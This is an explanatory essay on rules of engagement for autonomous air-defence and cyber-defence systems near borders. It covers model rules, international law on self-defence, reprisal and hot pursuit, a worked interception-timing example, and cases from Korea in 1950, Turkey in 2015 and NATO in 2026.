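# Rules of engagement for autonomous defensive systems: borders, pursuit and retaliation

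## What rules of engagement are and which defensive systems they govern

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders from political and military authorities that permit, limit or forbid the use of force in stated circumstances. They determine whether a ship may fire on an aircraft that will not identify itself, how close a patrol may go to a border, and whose permission a commander needs first. An autonomous defensive system is a weapon or computer program that, once switched on, can detect, select and act against an incoming threat without a further human decision. Some air-defence missile batteries have had an autonomous mode since the 1980s.

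Rules of engagement are an awkward fit for autonomous defensive systems because officers write them for people, who can hesitate, radio headquarters and wait. A system that has a minute or two to stop a missile has little time for that, and if it is near a border, its quickest shot may come down in another country. The question is whether rules set in advance can stop such a system from crossing a border or striking back before anyone has consulted the people responsible.

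### Who issues the rules

ROE for actual operations are generally secret, so the best public guide to them is a set of model rules. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) contains sample rules that any country can use for training or adapt for a real mission. Its drafters came from the British, Canadian, Australian and American forces and spent three years testing the text in workshops. The handbook is good evidence of how officers word such rules, but not of any particular battery's current orders.

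Rules of engagement (ROE) are approved by national authorities or, with national agreement, by the governing body of an international organisation such as the United Nations. Staff officers usually draft them with help from a legal adviser. Lower-level commanders may tighten the rules they receive but not loosen them. The rules are binding commands in some countries and only guidance in others.

Rules of engagement (ROE) combine law, policy and military need. Policy can narrow what the law allows but cannot add to it. A government may, for instance, order its forces to accept less incidental harm to civilians than the law would tolerate, or, to avoid a dispute, forbid shots across a border that its own lawyers think defensible. On the practical, military side, the *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), a manual for American military lawyers, describes ROE as commanders' tools for regulating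 force and lists the limits of the mission alongside law and political aims. The standing American rules it describes date from June 2005 and were still current in 2020.

NATO's definition, as quoted in *Control Through ROE in Military Operations* (Boddens Hosang, 2021), covers force and also "actions which might be construed as provocative". This matters at a border, where a neighbour may see an armed drone as a threat even if it flies up to the line and turns back without using force.

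### How a rule is worded

The handbook sorts its sample rules into numbered series, each with lettered options that run roughly from forbidding an action to permitting it. Many options contain a blank, marked SPECIFY, for a distance, a place, a weapon or a name. Series 50, on borders, shows the pattern:

- 50 A forbids entry into a named area.
- 50 B forbids approach closer than a stated distance.
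- 50 C forbids entry except in listed circumstances, and the handbook suggests self-defence as one of them.
- 50 D permits entry for a stated purpose, and 50 E permits it outright.

Rule 50 B amounts to a border margin, the distance inside the border at which a system must turn back or stop firing to be sure of not crossing. Rule 50 C needs care because a human patrol leader who reads "except in self-defence" will probably think of an emergency, while software given the same words has standing permission to cross whenever it classifies something as an attack.

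Cole and colleagues take a restrictive approach, in which commanders must assume they have no authority for any action the rules do not mention, apart from defending themselves and their own unit. A missile battery may therefore shoot at a drone that is diving on the battery. To shoot at a drone diving on the power station next door, it needs a further rule on protecting specified property, protecting people outside the force, or national self-defence, except perhaps where the station's destruction would endanger the battery's own crew. The choice of rule matters because the decision to invoke national self-defence stays at the highest levels of government.

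Some rules take effect only when a named commander activates them, either case by case or for a set period, area or mission. The handbook calls these retained rules. They are one form of reserved decision, a decision that only a higher authority may take. Pre-delegation, by contrast, gives permission in advance, so that a lower commander or a machine may act without asking again. Consultation means asking a named political, military or allied authority and receiving its answer before acting.

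### What triggers force

The handbook refers throughout to two triggers, hostile acts and hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the nation, its forces, or people and property that the rules designate. Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent hostile act, and it requires both the capability and the intention to attack.

Intention is hard to judge. Cole and colleagues list signs of it, including aiming weapons, adopting an attack profile, closing to within weapon-release range and failing to respond to warnings. They add that no checklist can settle the question, and they ask for a reasonable belief based on all the facts known at the time. Radar can measure an attack profile or a range well enough. Failure to respond is a poor clue with unmanned aircraft, because neither an attack drone nor a survey drone that has drifted off course has a crew to answer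 the radio.

Identification, or establishing what an object is and whether it is a threat, is closer to something a machine can apply. Series 31 lets drafters require a set number or combination of methods from a list that includes sight, thermal imaging, electronic friend-or-foe signals and the origin and behaviour of the track. A rule requiring any two of four listed methods could be written almost directly as code. Attribution is the separate task of establishing who is responsible for an attack and whether they intended it, and a battery can correctly identify an incoming drone without establishing who sent it.

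A defensive system can respond to an attack by interception, cross-border pursuit or retaliation. Interception is stopping an attack that is under way, such as shooting down an incoming drone. Cross-border pursuit is following a fleeing attacker into another state's territory or networks, by vehicle, weapon or computer code. Retaliation is force used against the attacker after an attack, or against the attack's source, that is not needed to stop the incoming weapon. The handbook allows pursuit in self-defence against forces that continue to show hostile intent, and lets ROE limit how far it may go. It also limits defensive force to what the threat requires, for as long as the threat lasts. International law treats the three responses differently, but in practice any force used after the incoming drone has been destroyed needs a justification other than stopping that drone.

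### The machines

Close-in guns are the simplest case. Warships carry Phalanx and Goalkeeper, radar-directed guns that fire at missiles in their last seconds of flight. Land forces put similar guns around bases and fit vehicles with small "active protection" systems against rockets and missiles. These systems count as autonomous weapons under *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) first published in October 2025, because they select and engage targets without human intervention after a person activates them.

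Missile batteries matter more near a border because they reach much further. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the think tank CNAS, uses the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis as its American examples. Both have an automatic mode for raids too large for human operators to handle and can quickly return to human control, which is especially important when friendly aircraft are in the same airspace.

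Interceptor drones are harder to classify. Under the ICRC definition, "locking on" to a pre-defined target does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. The definition therefore covers a drone that patrols and picks its own targets, but not one that an operator sends after a particular track, even if it then homes in unaided. The United States has been wary of patrolling weapons. It developed and successfully tested LOCAAS, a munition that could fly 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers, but never fielded it. According to CNAS, defence leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially as the search grew wider or longer. A drone patrolling near a border raises the same concern, along with the risk of a border violation.

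Automated cyber defences range from programs that block traffic or delete malicious code on their owner's network to programs that enter the computer an attack came from. Boddens Hosang puts ordinary antivirus tools used against random malware outside ROE, because civilian users face the same threat and respond in the same way. The handbook's rule 131 C permits "active computer network defence" once a named authority has authorised it, but the glossary does not define "active", so the drafter has to decide whether the rule covers entering computers abroad.

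Experts disagree somewhat about whether ROE suit such machines. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in weapon systems* requires the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to follow the applicable ROE. The Sanremo menu has no series for autonomous weapons. Tobias Vestner, in the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), thinks the existing form will work because ROE can specify the zone where operators may use a system, the tasks it may perform, the kind of human control, time checks, and the point at which an operator must go up the chain of command. Boddens Hosang, a legal official at the Dutch defence ministry, is more cautious. He thinks the classic concept can cope, but that ROE may eventually have to shift from rules for operators to weapon-specific rules. His caution seems right for a battery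 in automatic mode. Vestner's parameters are the correct ones, but the operator may have no time to apply them, in which case they have to be built into the system.

### Approving, supervising, or absent

Such systems differ in how far a person can intervene. With a human "in the loop", the system does part of the work, then waits for a person to approve the next step. With a human "on the loop", it acts by itself while a person supervises and can abort. In other systems, nobody can intervene. The American CAPTOR mine, fielded in 1979, worked that way. It was anchored in deep water, listened for submarines of a particular type, ignored surface ships, and could release a torpedo with no one watching. The risk of error was low mainly because there was almost nothing civilian to hit at that depth, whereas the air above a border has much more traffic.

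Human supervision gives less control over autonomous weapons than the term suggests. The ICRC reports that human operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. Boddens Hosang, responding to an earlier, similar ICRC statement, objects that this is not always so, and that once the weapon has fired, the operator can only shut the system down to prevent further shots. The second point matters more at a border, because a single missile is enough to cross it. Human approval can also fail. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. CNAS attributes the error to cognitive overload in the commanders.

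If no person approves each shot, the human decision comes earlier, when someone switches the system on. The ICRC even treats each attack as beginning at activation, though it acknowledges that views on this differ. Regardless of when an attack legally begins, whoever switches on an automatic mode pre-delegates the decision to fire, permitting every shot that the settings allow.

### Three ways over a border

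The most obvious border crossing is by a vehicle, such as an interceptor drone. The natural way to prevent this is a geofence, a software boundary that a vehicle or weapon is programmed not to cross.

A munition can also cross the border even if its launcher stays inside. A missile fired from home territory may hit its target over the neighbouring country, or miss and keep flying. An interception wholly inside the border can still scatter debris across it, and that debris may include the attacker's unexploded warhead.

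Last, an effect may cross a border without any soldier, aircraft or shell crossing it. For example, the owner of a server may regard code sent from abroad to disable it as an attack.

The wording of series 50 fits some of these cases better than others. Its stated purpose is to regulate the position of force units in relation to other states' territory, waters and airspace. An interceptor drone is arguably a force unit, but a missile in flight is a doubtful case, and falling debris and computer code are surely not force units. A battery could therefore obey rule 50 A and still drop a missile on the neighbour's side of the border. Drafters who want to forbid that have to add their own rule, and the handbook leaves spare letters for such additions.

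### A power station 12 km from the border

In an invented example, a power station lies 12 km inside a border. Attack drones approach at 50 metres per second and cruise missiles at 240. Radar normally detects both 20 km beyond the border, which is 32 km from the station. A missile battery stands beside the station, along with interceptor drones that fly at 80 metres per second.

| | Attack drone | Cruise missile |
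|---|---|---|
| Speed | 50 m/s | 240 m/s |
| Detection to border (20 km) | 400 s | 83 s |
| Border to station (12 km) | 240 s | 50 s |
| Total warning | 640 s | 133 s |

Even with more than ten minutes of warning, the fastest possible response to a drone can bring it down inside a neighbour's territory. Suppose an interceptor takes off at the instant of detection and flies straight at the drone, which is 32 km away. The two close at 50 + 80 = 130 metres per second, so they meet after 32,000 ÷ 130, or about 246 seconds. By then the interceptor has flown 19.7 km. The border is 12 km from its launch point, so it hits the drone 7.7 km inside the neighbour's territory.

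The station's defenders could build their system to do any of the following. Which of these actions may it take alone?

| Action | Kind | What crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Track, identify, raise the alarm | No force | Nothing |
| Shoot the attacker down near the station | Interception | Nothing |
| Shoot it down just inside the border | Interception | Possibly debris |
| Fire the battery at it while it is still beyond the border | Interception | Munition and debris |
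| Send an interceptor drone out to meet it | Interception | Vehicle and debris |
| Chase an attack drone that has turned back | Cross-border pursuit | Vehicle or munition |
| Strike the launch site | Retaliation | Vehicle or munition |
| Disable a server abroad | Interception if that stops an attack under way, otherwise retaliation | Code |

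## What international law allows at and beyond a border

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace. A state that relies on Article 51 must immediately report its actions to the Council. Force on another state's territory can also be lawful if that state consents or the Council authorises it. Most arguments about borders concern how far the right of self-defence extends.

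### Force and armed attack

According to Beer, "armed attack" in Article 51 is commonly read as narrower than "force" in Article 2(4). In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, ruled in a case between Nicaragua and the United States that only the gravest forms of force qualify as an armed attack. Under that ruling, a state can suffer unlawful force and still have no right of self-defence. The United States disagrees and treats every unlawful use of force as an armed attack. Just Security's *Legally Available Options in Response to Russia’s Penetrations of NATO Airspace* (2025) describes both positions and supports the Court's, as do most states.

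The narrow reading, under which only grave force counts as an armed attack, leaves a gap for air defence. Boeynaems (2025) gives the example of an unarmed surveillance plane in *Defending Territorial Integrity in case of Aerial Incursions*, a Belgian defence lawyer's briefing that does not state official policy. Under the narrow reading, the state may not use force against the plane. If every incursion is an armed attack, the state may use force to stop it, but then even a trivial crossing can start a fight.

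One solution lawyers have proposed is a lower threshold for armed attack in the air, because aircraft are fast and destructive. The Institut de droit international, a learned society of international lawyers, took a middle position in 2007, saying that a state facing a lesser attack may take "strictly necessary police measures" to repel it. These proposals concern an intruder already over the defender's own territory, so they offer little legal support for firing a battery across the border.

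Self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. Force is necessary only if the state has tried every feasible alternative or has no time to try them. It is proportionate if it is limited to what is needed to defeat the attack. Proportionality is rarely a problem with aircraft, as Just Security notes, because shooting the intruder down is usually the least force that will reliably remove it. Necessity is harder to establish, because although a state has generally exhausted the alternatives when a crewed fighter ignores an order to leave, a drone may be unable to receive the order.

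A state may defend itself before an attack lands. The classic test for this comes from an incident in 1837, when British forces in Canada entered the United States, burned the *Caroline*, a vessel that supported Canadian rebels, and killed two Americans. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, replied that self-defence requires a threat so sudden and overwhelming that the defender has no other option and "no moment for deliberation". Juraj Majcin's *Shooting Down an Enemy Aircraft is Far from Simple Under International Law* (European Policy Centre, 2025) applies this test to a squadron of fighters taking off toward a critical target. Once a missile is in flight, the attack has begun and imminence is no longer in question. The test therefore matters for any rule that would let a system strike first, for example at a launcher that has not yet fired.

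### Defence and reprisal

Lawyers usually call forcible retaliation "armed reprisal". It may involve the same weapons and target as self-defence, but as *Does One Illegality Merit Another?* explains, self-defence is meant to counter an attack, while a reprisal is meant to extract reparation or make the offender obey the law again. The Charter makes an exception for self-defence but not for punishment, so most lawyers conclude that Article 2(4) prohibits reprisals.

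The UN General Assembly declared in 1970 that states have a duty to refrain from reprisals involving force. The ICJ, in its opinion on nuclear weapons, also described peacetime armed reprisals as unlawful, as Rymarczyk (2025) notes. Rymarczyk records some dissent, from writers who thought that many real disputes fall between war and peace and that reprisals should be available there. That describes border clashes quite well, but it has not become the accepted view. (Separate rules govern reprisals between states already at war.)

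Continuing self-defence is lawful because one attack can consist of many blows. Suppose a launcher sends a drone every six minutes. Striking it after the third drone to prevent the fourth is defence, provided no milder measure would prevent it. The same strike the next morning, when the launcher has been packed up and nothing suggests another salvo, is a reprisal. Whether a strike is defence or reprisal depends on what the defender has good reason to expect next, and a record of past launches may not be enough to establish that.

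### Hot pursuit

Governments sometimes invoke "hot pursuit" to justify chasing an attacker over a land border, but the phrase has an exact meaning only at sea. Normally a ship on the high seas is subject only to the state whose flag it flies. Reuland, in *The Customary Right of Hot Pursuit Onto the High Seas*, describes an exception: a coastal state may chase and seize a foreign ship that it suspects of an offence in its waters and that flees to the high seas to avoid arrest. Article 111 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) sets the conditions:

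1. The authorities must have good reason to believe that the ship has broken the coastal state's laws.
2. When the chase begins, the ship or one of its boats must be in the state's internal waters, archipelagic waters, territorial sea or contiguous zone, a belt just outside the territorial sea. For some offences the chase may begin further out, for example in the safety zone around an offshore installation.
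3. The pursuer must first signal the ship to stop, from a distance at which the ship can see or hear the signal.
4. The chase must continue without interruption. An aircraft may hand over to a ship or another aircraft, but merely sighting the suspect is not enough.
5. Only warships, military aircraft, and authorised, clearly marked government craft may carry it out.
6. The right ends as soon as the ship enters the territorial sea of its own state or of a third state.

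A state that stops a ship outside its territorial sea without meeting these conditions owes compensation for any loss.

Coombs (2016) identifies the stop signal as a problem for hot pursuit with new technology. A fleeing drone boat, for instance, has nobody aboard to see or hear it. Article 111 also concerns arresting offenders and does not authorise sinking attackers. Warships on the high seas have complete immunity from the jurisdiction of other states, so a navy that fires on a hostile warship there has to justify it as self-defence.

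The right of hot pursuit does not carry over to land because a pursuer who crosses a land border immediately enters another state's territory, where a chase at sea would have to end. Before that point, the chase at sea runs through water that belongs to no state. The chapter *Hot Pursuit* similarly concludes that the doctrine is well established at sea but has not gained the same recognition on land or in the air.

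Some governments have invoked hot pursuit on land anyway, as Turkey did when it sent hundreds of troops into Iraq after an attack by Kurdish militants. When World Politics Review's *Global Insider* asked the law professor Geoffrey Corn about the law, he began with Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Can States Invoke ‘Hot Pursuit’ to Hunt Rebels?*, Michael Scharf thought nobody would complain if American forces in Iraq chased attackers straight back over the Syrian border, but that invading without an actual chase would stretch the law. Peter Danchin, also a law professor, called the idea an attempt to "twist the law of the sea doctrine into a self-defense idea". Danchin's view seems more accurate, because Scharf's first point is only a prediction that nobody would protest, which is weaker than a legal right.

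Pursuit over a land border therefore needs consent or a genuine self-defence claim. Neighbouring states can consent in advance, and Boeynaems lists hot-pursuit agreements among the things that make an overflight lawful. The Nippon Foundation has published a recommendation that states agree to let pursuits at sea continue into each other's territorial waters. Without such an agreement, an interceptor chasing an attack drone that is returning home should stop at the border, unless the drone is still part of an attack.

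### Attackers in a state that does not stop them

Self-defence is simplest if the state across the border launched the attack. But an armed group may have launched it from the territory of a state that took no part. Some governments hold that the attacked state may then use force there without the territorial state's consent if that state is "unwilling or unable" to deal with the group. The Dutch government has set three conditions: the group has carried out an armed attack, it launched the attack from the other state's territory, and that state cannot or will not stop the group's activities.

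Chachko and Deeks (2016), in *Which States Support the 'Unwilling and Unable' Test?*, collected incidents and official statements going back to 1945. They found ten explicit endorsements, from the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic, Canada, Australia, Russia, Turkey and Israel, and three implicit ones, from Belgium, Iran and South Africa. Syria, Venezuela, Ecuador, Cuba, Brazil and Mexico objected. They counted endorsements generously, listing a state as an endorser if it had clearly used the test once, even if it had criticised others for relying on it.

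Supporters argue partly that states have no good alternative. John Bellinger, then the State Department's legal adviser, asked in 2006 what else the United States should do if it located Osama bin Laden in a state that would not or could not act against him. He also claimed that over a century of practice, including the *Caroline* incident, supported his position.

Critics dispute that history. Olivier Corten, in *Unwilling or unable test*, traces the theory to the 1980s, when Israel and the United States used it with little support from other states, though Chachko and Deeks quote an American government lawyer making a similar argument about Cambodia in 1970. Brunnée and Toope (2017), in *Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors*, conclude that proponents have not attracted the consistent and widespread support that a change in customary law requires. Another objection, which Just Security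 has also covered, is that the test does not explain whether the territorial state loses its right to be free from force, or its right to defend itself against the intervening army.

States can also interpret "unwilling" very broadly. On 9 September 2025 Israel struck Hamas officials in Doha while Qatar was mediating between Hamas and Israel. Dadkhah Aseman and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *The Unwilling or Unable Doctrine and the Doha Strike*, point out that Qatar was hard to call unable because it had a functioning government in control of its territory. They argue that treating mediation as unwillingness would blur the difference between hosting talks and supporting attacks.

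The critics have the stronger case under current law, since thirteen endorsements are a weak basis for a rule that would bind nearly two hundred states. But several of the endorsers are major military powers, and a drafter should expect some allies to rely on the test. Whatever its legal status, the test is poorly suited to an automated system, because whether a government is unwilling depends on what others have asked of it and how it has responded, which a battery's radar can't detect.

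A related dispute is whether armed forces may cross one state's territory without its consent to defend themselves against another. Sonn (2025), a US Navy lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Crossing Your Neighbor's Rubicon* that they may if certain conditions are met. One of his examples is Israel's 1981 strike on the Iraqi reactor at Osirak, in which Israeli aircraft flew through Jordanian and Saudi airspace without consent. The Security Council condemned the strike but did not address the overflights in its resolution. Because the Council condemned the whole mission, that omission is weak support for a right of transit. The rule that neutral territory is inviolable, which Sonn also sets out, is much better established.

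### Aircraft and drones in national airspace

Any military aircraft that enters national airspace without permission violates sovereignty, whether or not it has a crew. Aircraft have no equivalent of innocent passage, the right of foreign ships to sail through territorial waters without stopping or causing harm. Entering by mistake does not excuse the violation. According to Just Security, there is an exception for *force majeure*, meaning events outside the state's control, such as bad weather or mechanical trouble, unless the state's own neglect caused them.

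Whether the entry is also a use of force depends on factors such as the aircraft's weapons, location and tactics, and the political context. Vanessa Vohs argues in *Testing NATO's Resolve* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025) that an unarmed reconnaissance drone breaches only sovereignty, whereas the mere presence of a military drone is at least a threat of force and so breaches Article 2(4). This test is simpler but hard to apply from the ground. Majcin observes that, until the moment of impact, the Poles could not know whether the drones that entered Poland in September 2025 were armed.

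Specialists disagree more sharply about when an incursion becomes an armed attack. They reached different answers on three Russian incursions that month:

| Incursion | Just Security | European Policy Centre | Völkerrechtsblog |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 19 drones over Poland | Reasonable to treat as an armed attack | Shooting them down was self-defence | Use of force, but no armed attack |
| Three MiG-31 fighters over Estonia for 12 minutes | Reasonable to treat as an armed attack | Use of force, but not in itself an armed attack | Use of force |
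| One attack drone over Romania for nearly an hour | The hardest case, but most states would probably feel entitled to treat it as one | Not assessed | Not assessed |

The disagreement over Estonia is about how much weight to give the context. Majcin looks mainly at the overflight itself. Just Security's analysis also considers the earlier incursions and Russia's threats, and argues that Russia should bear the risk of being misread. Even if the overflight was an armed attack, force would be lawful only if it was necessary. NATO's Secretary General, Mark Rutte, said the alliance had seen no immediate threat from the MiGs, and allied fighters made sure the MiGs left but did not fire on them.

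A drone can be easier to shoot down lawfully than a crewed fighter, even when it is less dangerous. The fighter's crew have a right to life under human rights law, which allows lethal force in law enforcement only to protect life or prevent serious injury from an imminent threat. Most of the experts Just Security cites would therefore generally require a self-defence claim before a state fires on a crewed aircraft. A drone has no crew, so on this view a state may destroy it as a law-enforcement measure if domestic law permits. Boeynaems is more hesitant. He classes drones as military aircraft and thinks the same law should apply to them, but he accepts that states use force against them more readily and that new customary law may be emerging.

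Crewed aircraft and drones also differ in how a defender can warn them. For a crewed intruder, Boeynaems lists graduated measures that include showing force, ordering the aircraft to turn back, forcing it to land and firing warning shots. Opening bomb doors or locking on a missile radar suggests an attack, while bad weather suggests that the aircraft entered by accident. Much of this is useless with a drone, so the defender may have to go straight from identification to force.

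Under the law of neutrality, if an intruder comes from a war between two other states, a neutral state must use the means at its disposal to end the incursion, by force if necessary. Boeynaems cautions that lawyers still disagree about how this duty fits with the UN Charter.

Romania has faced the problem repeatedly. On 29 May 2026 a Russian drone carrying explosives hit a block of flats in Galați and put two people in hospital. Coca-Constantinescu (2026), in *Romania dispatch*, considers the entry a violation of sovereignty whether or not Russia intended it, but leaves open whether it was an armed attack. Responsibility is less clear when jamming has diverted a drone. A 2025 Romanian law already permitted shooting down unauthorised drones in specified conditions. Radar tracked the Galați drone, but the defence ministry said there was too little time to intercept it.

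### Three acts at the power station

In the worked example, the attack drone crosses the border 400 seconds after detection and would reach the power station 240 seconds later.

Intercepting an attacking drone inside the border is the easiest act to justify. The drone has violated the state's airspace, has no crew and is heading for a power station, so law enforcement and self-defence both support shooting it down. An interceptor drone that takes off at the moment of detection would hit the attacker too early, 7.7 km inside the neighbour's territory. The state can avoid this by delaying the launch. The interceptor needs 150 seconds to fly the 12 km to the border (12,000 ÷ 80). If it takes off 250 seconds after detection, it meets the attacker at the border, and a later launch moves the interception inside. Debris may still fall on the far side, and a state that chose where to intercept would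 struggle to plead *force majeure*.

Interception over a consenting neighbour is lawful within the terms of the consent. Just Security gives the example of a state that allows others to use force against drones only in sensitive airspace, so that an engagement anywhere else violates that state's sovereignty. Suppose the neighbour permits interceptions up to 5 km from the border. An interceptor that launches as soon as the attacker is detected would meet it 2.7 km past that limit. The attacker reaches the 5 km line 300 seconds after detection, and the interceptor needs 212.5 seconds to fly the 17 km there, so it has to wait about 88 seconds before launching. The agreement should also specify the targets, because consent to destroy drones does not cover firing on a crewed aircraft.

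If the neighbour has not consented, the legality of using force across the border depends on who launched the drone. If the neighbour launched it as part of an armed attack, the defender's right of self-defence can extend across the border. But the force must be necessary, which is harder to show if the defender could have waited and hit the drone over its own territory. If an armed group launched it from the neighbour's soil, the defender has to rely on the "unwilling or unable" test.

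A strike on the launch site is the hardest to justify legally. If the drone flies itself, the strike cannot stop it after launch, so it does not count as interception of that drone. The strike is self-defence only if the site is part of a continuing attack or is about to launch another; otherwise it is a reprisal. The strike's legality therefore depends on where the drone took off, who was responsible and whether they have another one ready. The radar track does not show any of this, because the station first detects the drone 20 km beyond the border and the launch site may be much further back.

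### What the law leaves to policy

Rules of engagement cannot permit more than the law does, so adding the words "in self-defence" to a rule on launch sites does not make a reprisal lawful. Where lawyers disagree, a government has to choose an interpretation before it can write the rule. The American view of armed attack would support a broader rule on incursions than most allies' views would. Boeynaems notes that NATO air policing uses one set of rules of engagement, so in practice the common rule probably has to be acceptable to the more restrictive governments.

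A government that forbids all force beyond its border cannot fire at an attacker in the 20 km outside the border where its radar can already detect it. That leaves 240 seconds to stop the drone, or 50 seconds to stop a cruise missile.

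## Deciding who must approve a crossing or a retaliation

Once a government has decided how much force it will use at or beyond its border, it has to decide who may order that force. It can keep the decision, share it with allies, or delegate it to a commander, an operator or the software. Delegating saves time, but keeping the decision involves people who know things radar can't detect, such as whether the neighbour's foreign minister has just called to say a drone has strayed.

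### What each level adds

Boddens Hosang distinguishes three levels of command. The strategic level decides whether to take part in an operation and with what aims, the operational level directs it, and the tactical level carries out particular missions. A weapon's size does not determine which level must approve its use. His example is the "tactical" nuclear weapon, named for its yield and area of effect, which would certainly need strategic authorisation. An interceptor drone is small and cheap, but flying one into a neighbour's airspace can start a dispute between governments, so a minister may have to approve it.

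For an air-defence battery it helps to split the levels more finely. The times below are rough planning figures, not measurements.

| Who decides | Time needed | What this level adds |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | About a second | Speed, using only its own sensor data and settings |
| Operator | Several seconds | A check against civilian flights and anything odd about the track |
| Commander or duty officer | Tens of seconds to a few minutes | Other radars, other units, current orders |
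| Government | Minutes if a minister is standing by, otherwise hours | Diplomatic contacts and the authority to risk a war |
| Allies | Days or longer | Shared commitment, and a veto |

Seeking approval higher up the chain of command improves the political judgement but does little to improve identification. A minister on the telephone knows less about the track than the operator does and will usually rely on the operator's description of it. So it makes sense for operators to decide what an object is, and for higher authorities to decide only what the country is prepared to risk by shooting at it.

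Whoever writes the rules must also decide what happens if the higher level does not answer. Silence can count as refusal or as approval. The second arrangement is what the US Navy calls command by negation, in which a subordinate reports what he is about to do and goes ahead unless his superior forbids it. An attacker can exploit either arrangement by jamming the radio, which keeps the battery from firing if silence means refusal and can lead to a strike that nobody approved if silence means approval. Which of these is worse depends on the action, so using a single default for every action is a mistake.

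### Korea, 1950

In November 1950, American and other United Nations forces were advancing through North Korea towards the Yalu River, the border with Chinese Manchuria. MiG-15 fighters took off from the Chinese side, attacked over Korea and flew home. UN pilots had orders not to follow them. *Foreign Relations of the United States* (1950, volume VII), the State Department's record, shows how Washington handled the problem.

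Washington had already taken over one decision that month from Douglas MacArthur, the UN commander, who planned to bomb the bridges over the Yalu. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told him to postpone all bombing within five miles of the border, partly because the United States had promised to consult Britain before any action affecting Manchuria. After MacArthur protested, President Truman let him bomb only the Korean end of the bridges.

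On 13 November, Secretary of State Dean Acheson cabled American embassies that it might soon be necessary to let UN aircraft pursue their attackers two or three minutes' flying time into Manchuria. The State Department put this to six governments involved in the war. They objected strongly, mainly because they feared a wider war with China or the Soviet Union, and Washington dropped the idea.

This was full consultation, since the Americans asked, received answers and acted on them. They had time for it because they were deciding on a standing permission to cover all such chases. A pilot already on the tail of a MiG could not have waited for six replies.

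The proposed limit of two or three minutes would need converting into a distance before a machine could use it, and that distance would depend on the aircraft's speed. An aircraft flying at 900 km/h would cover 30 to 45 km in that time, while the interceptor drones at the power station, which fly at 80 metres per second, would cover 9.6 to 14.4 km.

The ban did not hold completely. American pilots crossed the Yalu many times later in the war, some with their superiors' knowledge, as the historian Kenneth Werrell described in *Across the Yalu* (2008). Software may do better than people here, because a drone with a working geofence and correct position data will turn back every time, no matter how valuable the target is.

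### Turkey, 2015

Turkey gave permission to use force in advance. After Syrian forces shot down a Turkish reconnaissance jet in June 2012, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, then prime minister, announced that Turkey would treat any military element that approached from Syria and posed a security risk as a military target. This new standing rule set a much lower threshold for using force than an attack.

On 24 November 2015, Turkish F-16s shot down a Russian Su-24 bomber under this rule. Turkey told the UN Security Council that it had warned two aircraft of unknown nationality ten times in five minutes, and that both then entered its airspace for 17 seconds. Russia denied that the bomber had crossed the border or received any warning. The bomber crashed in Syria, where fighters on the ground killed the pilot after he ejected.

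Seventeen seconds was too short to consult an ally. Five minutes of warnings might have been enough to reach a minister, but the rule did not depend on reaching one. NATO ambassadors met at Turkey's request later that day. Russia imposed economic sanctions and moved long-range air-defence missiles into Syria, and relations began to recover only when Erdoğan expressed regret the following June.

Turkey had written the rule for Syrian aircraft before Russia began its air campaign in Syria in September 2015. When Russian jets entered Turkish airspace that October, Turkish leaders said publicly that the rule applied to everybody. But a Russian bomber crossing a corner of Turkey on its way to a target in Syria was a different problem from a Syrian attack, and mishandling it would have far worse consequences. Erdoğan said afterwards that Turkey might have warned the aircraft differently if it had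 known the plane was Russian.

A battery in automatic mode would have the same weakness, but worse, because it can't hesitate as a pilot can. Two fairly simple changes could help. The rule could take nationality into account, so that the decision about an aircraft of unknown or unexpected nationality goes to a higher level unless the aircraft is attacking. The permission could also expire, say, every month unless a named official renews it, so that someone regularly has to consider whether the rule still fits the people on the other side of the border.

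### NATO's change of rules in 2026

For most of the history of NATO's patrol over the Baltic states, only national commands could authorize its jets to shoot. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have no fighters of their own, so allied jets have guarded their airspace since 2004, identifying and escorting intruders. In Air Force Magazine's *Providing a Clear Message*, Erich Siegmann, then chief of staff of NATO's air command, explained that these jets could not engage an aircraft unless they reverted to national command.

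Drones strain this arrangement. In June 2026, diplomats described a plan to give more freedom to the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), the American general Alexus Grynkewich. Ziarul de Gardă's *Aliații NATO vor să ofere comandantului suprem mai multă libertate*, citing Politico, reported that he would be able to move equipment around the alliance and set alert levels without formal approval each time. The plan would also bring ground-based missile defences into the same mission as the jets.

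NATO allies agreed at their Ankara summit on 7 and 8 July to turn the Baltic air patrol into an air-defence mission. Pilots now need no further political approval from capitals to destroy objects that pose a direct threat, according to LB.ua's *НАТО змінює місію повітряного патрулювання Балтії на місію протиповітряної оборони* (2026), which cites Reuters. Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said NATO's air operations centre in Uedem, Germany, would take the decisions.

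It is hard to tell how much changed in practice. A Romanian F-16 from the mission had already shot down a stray drone over Estonia on 19 May, and a French Rafale had shot one down over Latvia on 8 June. NATO command took the decision in those cases too, according to Grosswald's *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission*, so the summit may partly have confirmed what commanders were already doing. NATO is still rewriting its standing air-defence plan to align it with national plans, according to *Sense, Make Sense, Act* from JAPCC, the alliance's air power centre. The "air-defence mission" label has also spread beyond the Baltic. *Türkiye assumes Nato air defence mission in Romania* (Singsit, 2026) uses it for the deployment of five Turkish F-16s that took over from Spain in Romania in December.

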